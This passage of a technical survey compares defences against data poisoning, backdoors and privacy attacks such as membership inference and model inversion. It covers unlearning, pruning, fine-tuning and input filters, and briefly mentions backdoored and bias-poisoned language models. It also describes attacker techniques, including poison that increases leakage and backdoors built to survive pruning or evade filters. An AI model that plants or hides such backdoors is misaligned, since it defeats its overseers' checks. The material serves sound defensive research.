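Carlini and colleagues set the attack to raise a false alarm on only 0.01% of images outside the training set. At that setting, it originally identified 1.5% of the training images. Most of these were among the 5,000 images later deleted, and the attack identified only 0.1% of the rest. They therefore expected a rate of 0.1% after the deletion, but the attack identified 0.6% of the new models' training images. Deletion was over six times less effective than expected because images that had been safe became exposed. They call this the privacy onion effect, since removing one layer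 of exposed images uncovers another.

They ruled out several simpler explanations. Measurement noise was not the cause, because two independent sets of 100,000 models produced almost identical rankings of the images (a correlation of 0.9998). The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as effective as before. They also tested whether networks have a fixed capacity for memorising odd images, some of which the deletion had freed. This does not seem to be the case, because the newly exposed images were no safer when 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 replaced the deleted ones.

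This seems to happen because an unusual image stands out more once the few training images like it are removed. To test this, the team chose target images and, for each one, deleted the 25 training images whose absence most helped the attack. The table gives the attack's average advantage, which is zero for random guessing and one for an attack that is always right.

| Ten target images | Advantage before | Advantage after deleting 25 images |
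|---|---|---|
| Those most exposed by the original deletion | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Chosen among the safest | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the images in the first row, deleting all 5,000 raised the advantage to 0.80, so 25 well-chosen deletions accounted for more than half of the increase. An attacker who controls some of the training data could exploit this by requesting the deletion of samples that protect a particular victim. A privacy check is valid only for the dataset the model was trained on, so the operator should repeat it after every substantial deletion.

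Carlini and colleagues tested membership inference and did not attempt inversion. The effect probably carries over to attacks that recover individual memorised samples, which also depend on samples that stand out. It matters less for inverting a class, which relies on what the samples have in common. Deleting 5,000 unusual or mislabelled images might even make the typical member of each class slightly clearer.

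The tests by Graves and colleagues also suggest that removing data can defeat membership inference without preventing inversion. On CIFAR-100, their membership attack initially detected 97% of a set of target images. Fine-tuning without those images reduced this to 9% after one pass and to zero after three. On handwritten digits, inversion still produced a recognisable 3 after ten passes of fine-tuning without the removed data. The comparison is loose because the datasets differed and one test removed individual images while the other removed a class. But an operator worried about inversion should test for it directly, because a model that passes a membership test may still be vulnerable to inversion.

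### Comparing the model before and after removal

Removing data creates a second version of the model, and the difference between the two versions contains information about the removed data. In approximate unlearning, the operator may remove a sample by taking one gradient step, which changes the weights in proportion to that sample's gradient. An attacker with both sets of weights can then search for an image that would produce the same gradient, much as an eavesdropper in federated learning reconstructs an image from a client update. Retraining from scratch hides the sample better, because random variation between training runs also changes the weights.

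Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tested whether an inversion attack could reconstruct images deleted from an image classifier's training data. They trained each network on 80% of the data, fine-tuned it for one pass on the rest, and then removed a single image from the fine-tuning data. After approximate unlearning, the attack reconstructed the main object in the deleted image well enough to recognise it. After retraining, the attack generally failed, although some objects became recognisable when the fine-tuning set contained only eight images. Deleting many images at once also made reconstruction harder, but when 128 were deleted together, the attack still recovered recognisable parts of some of them, such as a cat's eye.

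A user who can't see the model's weights may still find out which class lost data. Before the data is removed, the user makes a few artificial images that the model assigns to each class with near-certainty. Afterward, the user submits the same images again and looks for the class whose confidence has dropped the most. Hu and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned on about 50 images per class, using ten artificial images per class. The table shows how many of the ten classes the attack identified correctly when each in turn lost some or all of its data.

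| Share of the class removed | After approximate unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Retraining therefore protects the content of a deleted image much better than it protects the fact that a class has lost data.

They also tried three ways of altering the unlearned model before release: adding noise to the unlearning step, deleting the least important weights, and fine-tuning on 100 additional images. They used LPIPS to measure how different each reconstruction looked from the original, and treated a score of 0.5 as the point at which the image becomes too blurred to be useful. Adding noise gave a score of 0.49 and kept 93% of the undefended model's accuracy. Deleting 80% of the weights gave 0.48 and kept 83% of the accuracy, while deleting 90% gave 0.56 but kept only 59%.

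Hu and colleagues conclude that all three defences greatly reduce accuracy, but their figures for fine-tuning don't support this. At one step size, fine-tuning reached 0.50 and raised accuracy by 17%. The more serious doubt is whether the threshold is strict enough, because an image can pass it and still reveal something about the original. In another of their experiments, a reconstruction that scored 0.556 still showed the outline of an animal.

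In federated learning, the server has access to much more than the models before and after unlearning. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) considers a server that follows the protocol but keeps every update it receives. The server adds up a client's updates from the original training, giving more weight to rounds in which that client contributed a larger share of the total change. It does the same for the unlearning rounds and subtracts one sum from the other. The difference approximates the gradient of the deleted data.

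The tests used ten clients and mostly very small datasets. When each client held eight images and deleted one, the server could reconstruct the deleted image after both retraining and approximate unlearning, though more clearly after approximate unlearning. With 256 images per client, the attack still worked on approximate unlearning, but after retraining only one of the four examples shown was clear. Deleting four images at once blurred the reconstructions, and some images could not be recovered at all. The server could also identify all the removed classes in every trial when up to three were removed, and in 80% of trials when four were removed.

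Removing an entire client was harder to exploit. With one image per client, the attack succeeded, but with eight it recovered only part of the data, and the images were blurred. The attack worked best with a weight of 0.9 on the client's old updates and 0.1 on the difference between the two global models, so most of its information came from the original training. The archives of old updates that FedRecover and FedEraser require are therefore a risk even to clients that never ask for deletion.

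Zhou and Zhu tested two defences. In the first, gradient pruning, each client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero during training. In the second, clients add random noise to their gradients. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Gradient pruning | 50% of entries removed | 78.32% |
| Gradient pruning | 60% removed | 72.27% |
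| Gradient pruning | 80% removed | 62.21% |
| Random noise | Standard deviation 0.001 | 80.64% |
| Random noise | Standard deviation 0.003 | 76.43% |
| Random noise | Standard deviation 0.009 | 65.32% |

The paper recommends either pruning 60% of the entries, which lowers accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, or adding noise of 0.003, which lowers it by almost eight. Even these settings may be slightly too weak, because the paper describes the attack as failing above those values. Few operators would accept such a loss to protect one deleted image, and secure aggregation would address the problem more directly by hiding individual updates from the server.

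For a centrally trained model, simpler precautions should help. The operator can keep the weights private, destroy old copies, and handle a month's deletion requests in a single round of retraining. These precautions don't help if the weights are already public, since anyone may have kept the old version. The risk matters less when the operator is removing a backdoor, because the attacker already knows what the poisoned samples contain. But a removal list usually includes some clean samples that a detector flagged by mistake, and those may belong to real people.

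### Poison that makes a model leak more

In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), the attacker poisons the training data to learn about other people's samples. The attacker adds the poisoned samples once, before training, and can then only query the finished model. These samples are meant to make the model behave very differently depending on whether a particular target sample was in the training set.

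A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by majority vote among the $k$ most similar training samples, shows how this can work. With $k = 5$, an attacker who wants to know whether a certain photograph labelled "healthy" was in the training data can add four exact copies of it, two labelled "healthy" and two labelled "ill", and a slightly altered copy labelled "ill". If the photograph was already in the data, its five nearest neighbours are the original and the four exact copies, and "healthy" wins by three votes to two. If it was not, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "ill" wins. The attacker therefore learns the answer with certainty from a single query.

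The effect is less clear-cut in neural networks but still large. Adding eight poisoned samples to CIFAR-10 let a membership attack correctly identify 59% of target images, up from 7%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a language model, finding a secret six-digit number typically took 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences. Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning did the most harm to the samples that were initially safest.

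If the operator finds all of this poison and retrains from scratch, the new model is trained on the same data as one that nobody attacked, so the detection rate should return to about 7%. If the operator misses some of it, much of the extra leakage may remain, because so few samples are enough to cause it. The poison might be easy to find, because Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to disguise it. In the nearest-neighbour example, a search for near-identical samples with conflicting labels would uncover it immediately.

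Backdoors don't appear to have the same effect. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, compared the *Truth Serum* attack with four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results with 250 poisoned samples for the two that left the model working properly. A membership accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Membership accuracy |
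|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.94% | 58.30% |
| *Truth Serum* poison | 85.94% | 86.08% |
| BadNets backdoor | 90.85% | 56.68% |
| TaCT backdoor | 90.84% | 51.86% |

The backdoors reduced the leakage slightly or not at all. Goto and colleagues explain this by the activity inside the networks, where *Truth Serum* poison turned the target sample into an outlier and backdoors did not. The other two attacks, LIRA and IBD, normally need as many triggered samples as clean ones. With too few, they produced inaccurate models (43.49% accuracy for LIRA in the same test), so their failure to increase leakage is weak evidence about well-made versions of those backdoors.

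Operators should therefore not expect removing an ordinary backdoor to improve privacy. A drop in clean accuracy combined with an unexpectedly successful membership test would be a better reason to look for poisoned data meant to weaken privacy. Neither study measured class inversion, so it remains unknown whether poisoning can make a face easier to reconstruct.

### Retraining with a different objective

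Deleting data can't protect a class that has to stay in the model. An operator can instead retrain on the same data with a procedure that reveals less about it.

Differential privacy offers the strongest guarantee of this kind. It limits how much any one sample can affect the trained model. If the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by a single sample, then for any set $E$ of possible outcomes of the training algorithm $A$,

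$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means training would have been almost equally likely to produce the same model without the sample, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance that this guarantee fails. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise.

This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results on CIFAR-10 in which the best model with $\varepsilon$ near 1 reached only 60% accuracy, compared with over 99% for models without privacy protection. Exceeding 80% required an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, which makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ about 3,000 and the privacy guarantee very weak.

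The guarantee also suits class inversion poorly because it covers one sample at a time and weakens quickly for groups. For $k$ samples the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with 50 photographs of one person and $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A model can satisfy the definition and still contain a recognisable average of those photographs. This fits the finding in *The Secret Revealer* that standard differential privacy did little to stop its attack. A stricter version could treat all 50 photographs as one unit, but the model would then behave almost the same with or without them, so it couldn't reliably recognise that person.

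Differential privacy is much better suited to membership inference and memorised samples. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspiciously unusual samples during training without weakening the formal guarantee. Existing tests detected almost no leakage about planted samples from the filtered models, and accuracy fell only slightly. Because of the onion effect, they also checked whether the filter exposed other samples, and found none that leaked at a rate comparable to planted samples in unfiltered training. They caution that low measured leakage shows resistance only to known tests.

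Other objectives target inversion more directly. Wang, Zhang and Jia, in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2021), penalise the amount of information that the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ carries about its input $X$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \lambda \, I(X; \hat{Y})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, while a very large $\lambda$ would make the model give the same answer to every input. Useful models need a value in between. To tell 1,000 equally common people apart, a prediction has to carry about ten bits of information, and the penalty tends to reduce any information beyond that. The attacker gets less information, but those ten bits are what he needs to steer his search towards the right person.

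The labels used in training also affect how easily a model can be inverted. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, moves a little of each label's weight from the correct class to the others. With $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/C$ for the correct class and $\alpha/C$ for every other class. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 0.91 and 0.01. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), found that ordinary smoothing makes inversion easier, while a negative factor makes it harder. With ten classes and $\alpha = -0.05$, the targets become 1.045 and −0.005, which pushes the model away from the wrong classes. An operator planning to retrain for other reasons should at least check whether the original settings included positive smoothing.

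Liu and Chen's *Trap-MID* (2024) misleads the attacker instead of trying to reduce what the model reveals. The operator trains the model to output a class whenever an image contains that class's secret trigger. Adding the trigger raises the class's score more easily than reproducing the person's face does, so an inversion attack tends to recover the trigger instead of the person's features. Liu and Chen report better protection than earlier defences against several attacks, without extra data or much more computation.

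These trapdoors work like backdoors, so anyone who recovers a trigger might be able to add it to another photograph and make the model identify the wrong person. The operator should be especially cautious about using them in a system that controls access to a building or an account.

### Whether backdoor cleaning would remove the trapdoors

A later attempt to remove a malicious backdoor would probably weaken Trap-MID's protection. This is an inference from how the repairs work, not a measured result. Retraining from scratch with the ordinary objective would remove the trapdoors, because the new model would never learn their triggers. A detector that looks for small groups of samples with a shared pattern could flag the operator's own trapdoor images as poison. Shrinking the weights that respond to a malicious trigger, or training the model to ignore that trigger, might also affect the trapdoors.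 In the language models that Bouger and colleagues studied, removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others.

*Trap-MID* uses a separate trigger for each class, so a repair that targets only the few weights tied to the attacker's trigger could leave most of the trapdoors intact. Clean accuracy would look normal either way, so the operator can't use it to tell whether the trapdoors survived. It would be safer to remove the malicious backdoor first, then train the trapdoors into the repaired model and test it against inversion attacks again.

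An attacker who has the weights could use the same repairs against the defence. He could fine-tune a private copy of the model on public photographs until the trapdoors fade, then run his inversion attack on the copy. The attack might still fail, because fine-tuning might also degrade the information the model retains about the people in its training set. Trapdoors therefore probably protect more reliably when outsiders can query the model but can't download it.

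## Pruning and fine-tuning the model instead of removing data

Most of the repairs described so far start from a list of samples or clients to remove, but a company that buys a finished model may be unable to compile one. It can still apply pruning and fine-tuning, which need only the model's weights and a small set of trusted clean data, and the company may have a few hundred such examples of its own. Neither method requires the original training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The drawback is that the network has already learned the backdoor, and the operator often has no triggered input to test whether the edit removed it.

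### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the finding by Gu and colleagues that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. Because these neurons are inactive on ordinary inputs, the operator can look for them without knowing the trigger.

The operator first runs clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The operator then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average output, and measures accuracy on the clean data after each removal. When accuracy has fallen by a set amount, the operator stops removing neurons and fine-tunes the smaller network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

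Pruning tends to go through three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them weakens the backdoor. After that, pruning removes neurons that respond to clean inputs, and accuracy falls. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons had been removed. An operator without triggered inputs can't see that drop and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls. When Liu and colleagues stopped after a 4% loss of accuracy, pruning alone had reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

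An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that clean inputs use, leaving the inactive neurons as decoys for the defender to prune. With this attack on the face model, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. The networks in these tests use neurons that output $a = \max(0, \, w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the neuron's input, $w$ its weights and $b$ a constant. The gradient that training uses to correct the weights is

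$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \, x & \text{if } w \cdot x + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If only the trigger activates a neuron, fine-tuning on clean data produces a gradient of zero for its weights, so the gradient doesn't change them. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps would shrink such a weight by only about 5%.

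Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning because each acts on neurons that the other misses. Pruning removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, while fine-tuning changes neurons that the trigger shares with clean inputs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for ordinary attacks and for attacks designed to survive pruning.

| Task | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
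|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any misclassification of a sign bearing the trigger counted as a success. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack, but the speech results contradict this.

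Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics cards. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the six days or more that AlexNet, their speech network, can take to train from scratch. That figure probably refers to a much larger dataset than their 3,000 speech samples, so fine-tuning would have saved less time in this case.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes, because a neuron's activity doesn't reliably show whether it carries the backdoor. They found that deliberately perturbing neurons breaks a backdoored model much more easily than a clean one, and that the backdoored model then tends to give the attacker's label to clean inputs. The extra samples that poisoning adds to the target class don't seem to explain this, since a clean model trained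 on similarly unbalanced data was about as stable as an ordinary clean model.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. Leaving out the corresponding changes to the constants $b$, the operator solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \left[ \alpha \, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w) + (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta_i| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta) \odot w\big) \right]$$

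where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean data and $\odot$ means that each neuron's weights are multiplied by its own value. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second finds the most damaging set of small changes $\delta$ and adjusts the masks so that the model remains accurate despite them. Masks fall towards zero for the neurons that make the model fragile, and the operator removes those with the lowest values.

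Wu and Wang report that ANP removes backdoors with as little as 1% of the clean data and no obvious loss of accuracy. The example they published with their code uses 500 CIFAR-10 images and 2,000 iterations. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* describes a later method that identifies suspect neurons to prune by training the model to make errors on a few clean samples, then to recover on the same samples.

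### Flipping updates in a federated model

Pruning also suits a federated server that can't identify the malicious clients. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) adapts pruning by reversing the weight changes that low-activation neurons learned in training, instead of deleting those neurons. The server needs a small clean dataset and the initial weights of one fully connected layer, which combines the features that earlier layers detect.

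After training, the server runs the clean data through the model and records the average value $x_i$ of each input to that layer. Let $w_0^{[i]}$ be the initial weights attached to input $i$ and $\Delta w^{[i]}$ their total change over training. For a threshold $\lambda$, the repaired weights are

$$w^{[i]*} = \begin{cases} w_0^{[i]} - \Delta w^{[i]} & \text{if } x_i \leq \lambda \\ w_0^{[i]} + \Delta w^{[i]} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

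If a weight started at 0.1 and ended at 0.5, flipping changes it to −0.3, whereas pruning would set it to zero. Neither change has much effect on how the model handles clean images, because they rarely activate that input. The server raises $\lambda$ in small steps and stops when accuracy on the clean data has fallen too far. In the experiments, the drop was at most 3.5 points. The server then rescales the layer to its original overall size.

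Flipping may work better than pruning because backdoors don't always depend on quiet neurons alone. If a trigger adds 3 points to the target label's score through a quiet neuron and 2 through a busy one, pruning the quiet neuron still leaves the trigger adding 2 points. If the quiet neuron's initial weight was close to zero, flipping it turns the 3 into −3, so the trigger lowers the target's score by 1 point.

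Ding and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. They pruned and flipped the same layer. When the clients' data was dissimilar, each malicious client also inserted only part of the trigger. The next table shows their results averaged over three target labels.

| Clients' data | Measure | No repair | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | ASR | 97.3% | 54.6% | 0.1% |
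| Similar | Clean accuracy | 85.1% | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| Dissimilar | ASR | 94.5% | 86.7% | 1.8% |
| Dissimilar | Clean accuracy | 79.1% | 73.6% | 76.0% |

Pruning did much better on handwritten digits and letters, where it often matched FLAIN. In another test, FLAIN kept the attack success rate near zero on CIFAR-10 even when half the clients were malicious.

Like gradient ascent, flipping may cause the model to give triggered images a different wrong label. Ding and colleagues don't report how many triggered images the repaired model classified correctly, so an operator who obtains the trigger should check this.

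FLAIN used 600 clean images on CIFAR-10 (60 per class), while the fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues compared with FedRecover needed about 1,000 digit images. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, argues that requiring clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This objection is fair if the server would have to collect the data from clients, but weaker if it can use public images or pay volunteers. FLAIN also has a privacy advantage over most federated repairs because it uses only the initial and final global models. The server therefore doesn't have to keep any client's updates, and in principle the method works with secure aggregation.

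### Comparing the repairs on the same poisoned models

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks and models differ. In *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Aramandla (2024) applied pruning, fine-tuning, unlearning and retraining to the same poisoned ResNet-18 models. The models were trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% or 10% of the images poisoned. Two attacks blended a faint pattern into the whole image, one added a faint patch, and one altered the image's frequencies.

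Fine-tuning and ANP received between 100 and 3,000 clean images. The other methods received a list of suspected poisoned images that was either entirely correct or partly wrong. A half-correct list contained half of the poisoned images and an equal number of clean ones. This is a harsher test than that of Goel and colleagues, whose lists contained no clean images.

The table averages the results over the four attacks. The gradient ascent method is a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that used the supplied list instead of searching for poisoned data itself. Both this method and Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) also used the rest of the training data.

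| Repair | Data supplied | ASR, 1% poison | Accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 10% poison | Accuracy, 10% poison | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% | 89.4% | None |
| Fine-tuning | 500 clean images | 52.2% | 82.8% | 71.5% | 84.1% | Short training |
| Fine-tuning | 3,000 clean images | 39.3% | 83.6% | 20.6% | 82.5% | Short training |
| ANP | 500 clean images | 50.7% | 74.5% | 11.4% | 83.1% | Repeated perturbation and pruning |
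| ANP | 3,000 clean images | 27.5% | 86.8% | 6.6% | 88.2% | Repeated perturbation and pruning |
| SSD | Correct list | 10.1% | 85.4% | 8.9% | 86.9% | No training |
| SSD | Half-correct list | 46.5% | 89.8% | 54.1% | 89.5% | No training |
| Gradient ascent | Correct list | 5.4% | 91.1% | 2.3% | 90.7% | Short training |
| Gradient ascent | Half-correct list | 82.4% | 91.1% | 2.1% | 79.1% | Short training |
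| Retraining | Correct list | 11.7% | 82.8% | 6.8% | 83.9% | New training run |
| Retraining | Half-correct list | 82.5% | 83.7% | 93.7% | 82.8% | New training run |

The dissertation gives no running times. Most of the repairs that involved training lasted about 20 passes over the data, so fine-tuning on 500 images would process about 10,000 images, compared with ten million in the original training.

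Gradient ascent did best on both measures when the removal list was correct. With a half-correct list, retraining left the backdoor largely intact, and pruning with ANP and 3,000 clean images was much more effective. An operator who doubts the removal list but trusts a few thousand clean images therefore has good reason to try pruning before retraining.

ANP was less reliable when there was less poison. With 500 clean images and the patch attack at 1% poison, it reduced clean accuracy from 88.7% to 47.7% and left the ASR at 97.9%. Wu and Wang's example also used 500 clean images, or 1% of the data, so their success doesn't carry over to every attack. Perhaps the neurons behind a backdoor are harder to identify when it is learned from fewer samples, or the settings were poorly suited to this case.

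The retraining results are a weak baseline. Removing 1% of the images shouldn't lower accuracy by seven points, so the new models were probably not trained for as long as the originals. The ASR was also oddly high, at 11.7%, after all the poison was removed. The remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes on images that the trigger distorted. But the dissertation also allows for retraining from a checkpoint, and if that checkpoint was already poisoned, part of the backdoor may have survived.

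### Which comparisons to trust

*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how 183 papers on backdoor defences tested their methods. More than 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, simple image datasets. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only about 5% reported running time.

Aramandla's comparison covers one dataset and one network, and it doesn't test an adaptive attacker or report running times. Liu and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about pruning, and they used three tasks, but all their models were convolutional networks and all their attacks were from 2017 or variants of those.

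Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using three datasets, four networks and five attacks. They did not test fine-pruning or ANP, so the results don't show how those two compare with newer methods. The most similar method they tested was neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. On CIFAR-100, NAD was among the best methods, with an ASR of about 25% and accuracy in the mid-60s to mid-70s on convolutional networks. On ImageNet, it severely reduced accuracy on every network they used.

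They used each method's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they would after careful tuning. But an operator who doesn't know the attack can't tune a defence against it. Aramandla tested another method, I-BAU, which trains the model to resist simulated triggers, and found that it often failed completely unless its settings were exactly right. I-BAU also did poorly in the larger study.

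Some repairs harmed models that had no backdoor. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, compared with 82.4% for the defence that preserved accuracy best. An operator who only vaguely suspects a backdoor should therefore keep the original model until tests show that the repaired one is better.

When Abad and colleagues ran the same test ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a difference of a few points between two single runs means little. In Aramandla's results, the ranking of SSD and retraining with a correct list could easily change on a repeat run. The failure of retraining with a half-correct list is more believable, because the gap is very large and Goel and colleagues independently found the same thing. The advantage of fine-pruning over fine-tuning on speech is also large, and both repairs started from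 the same poisoned model.

There is less evidence on language models. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested two defences against attackers who build the model themselves and make it biased about a chosen topic. One defence, CROW, fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. The other compares the model's output with that of a second model. Both weakened the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of computation. Das and colleagues used CROW to represent fine-pruning and similar methods, arguing that activity inside a network already reflects its weights. They did not test fine-pruning itself, which could do better or worse.

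### Backdoors that remain dormant

A low attack success rate after a repair may mean that the backdoor is gone, or that its weights remain but have too little effect to change the model's answer. In the second case, later training could make the backdoor work again. Operators often train a model further after returning it to service, for example to add new data or adapt it to another task.

The gradient calculation above shows how this can happen. Clean fine-tuning doesn't update a neuron that only the trigger activates. It may reduce the ASR by changing other parts of the network, but the neuron still detects the trigger, and later training may strengthen its influence again. Fine-tuning also moves the weights to a nearby point with low loss on clean data. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker could choose the starting weights so that this point still contains the backdoor.

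Two results described earlier show that further training on clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In the FedCARE experiments, it revived a backdoor that gradient ascent had removed. It also strengthened a backdoor in the language models trained to operate a computer, where no one had attempted removal.

Neither experiment involved a pruned model. Liu, Ding and Aramandla measured the ASR after the repair but did not then run another round of ordinary training, so their figures don't show how long a repair lasts. Pruning has one advantage here if the operator deletes the neurons. Masking them leaves their weights in the file, and anyone who removes the mask restores them. Deletion doesn't help with a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary inputs, since those neurons have to stay.

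Retraining from scratch on fully cleaned data avoids the risk that later clean training will revive the backdoor, because the new model never learned it. An attacker would have to poison new data. A model repaired by pruning or fine-tuning might also relearn an old backdoor from fewer poisoned samples than a new model would need, which would matter if the original source is still supplying data. The advantage of retraining depends on a complete removal list.

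Some methods try to prevent a return without full retraining. FedCARE restricts later training, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to all the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor along with everything else the model had learned, since extreme noise amounts to starting from random weights. They don't determine how much noise would be enough. An operator who plans to keep training a pruned model could borrow FedCARE's restrictions, but these worked after gradient ascent and may not work after pruning.

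### What pruning does to model inversion

Fine-pruning is unlikely to prevent model inversion. Inversion relies on the features the model uses to recognise a class, and those lie mostly in the neurons that are active on clean inputs, which fine-pruning is designed to keep. Fine-tuning on clean data then strengthens those features.

The fine-pruning, FLAIN and same-model experiments measured ASR and clean accuracy but did not test inversion. The closest evidence comes from two studies described earlier. In tests by Graves and colleagues, fine-tuning alone did not fully prevent inversion. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, deleting most of a model's weights blurred the reconstructions but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. That attack compared two versions of the model, and the defence removed the least important weights throughout the network, so the result can't be used to predict what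 happens when an operator prunes a backdoor from one layer. Pruning gradients during federated training is also a different technique, because it leaves the finished network's neurons in place.

Removing a backdoor could make one class easier to invert. In a backdoored face-recognition model, the trigger quickly raises the target person's score, so an inversion attack on that person may recover the trigger instead of the face, as can happen with the deliberate trapdoors in *Trap-MID*. After pruning removes the backdoor, the attack would have to search for the person's actual features. This is an inference from how the two attacks work, and an operator could test it by inverting the target class before and after pruning and comparing the images.

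## Blocking suspicious inputs and clients without repairing the model

An operator who discovers a backdoor may need days to repair the model and test the result. If the service has to keep running in the meantime, the operator can, without changing the weights, block inputs that seem to contain a trigger and return less detailed outputs to make model inversion harder. In federated learning, the server can reject or down-weight suspicious client updates while training continues.

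### Blending an input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that most attackers want a trigger that works on any image. Such a trigger should still determine the model's answer when the rest of the image is heavily altered.

Gao and colleagues' filter makes several copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image and runs the model on the blends. In their example, an attacker poisoned 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits so that the model would classify images with a small square in the corner as 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the model predicted 7 every time.

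The filter measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and low when it is sure of one. If $p_i(x^{(n)})$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$th blended copy, the score is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} p_i(x^{(n)}) \log_2 p_i(x^{(n)})$$

A blended copy with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 contributes 1.49 bits of entropy to the score, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 contributes only 0.08. The operator computes the score for a set of clean images, sets the threshold so that 1% of them fall below it, and blocks any input that scores lower. Gao and colleagues report that the filter missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall at that setting. The filter doesn't require access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger, but with 100 blends the model runs 101 times for every input.

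### How input filters perform on other attacks

The blending test works less well when a trigger doesn't dominate the whole input. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can design backdoors to evade the test. Triggers that work only on images of certain classes probably also make it less reliable, because blending changes the class an image appears to show.

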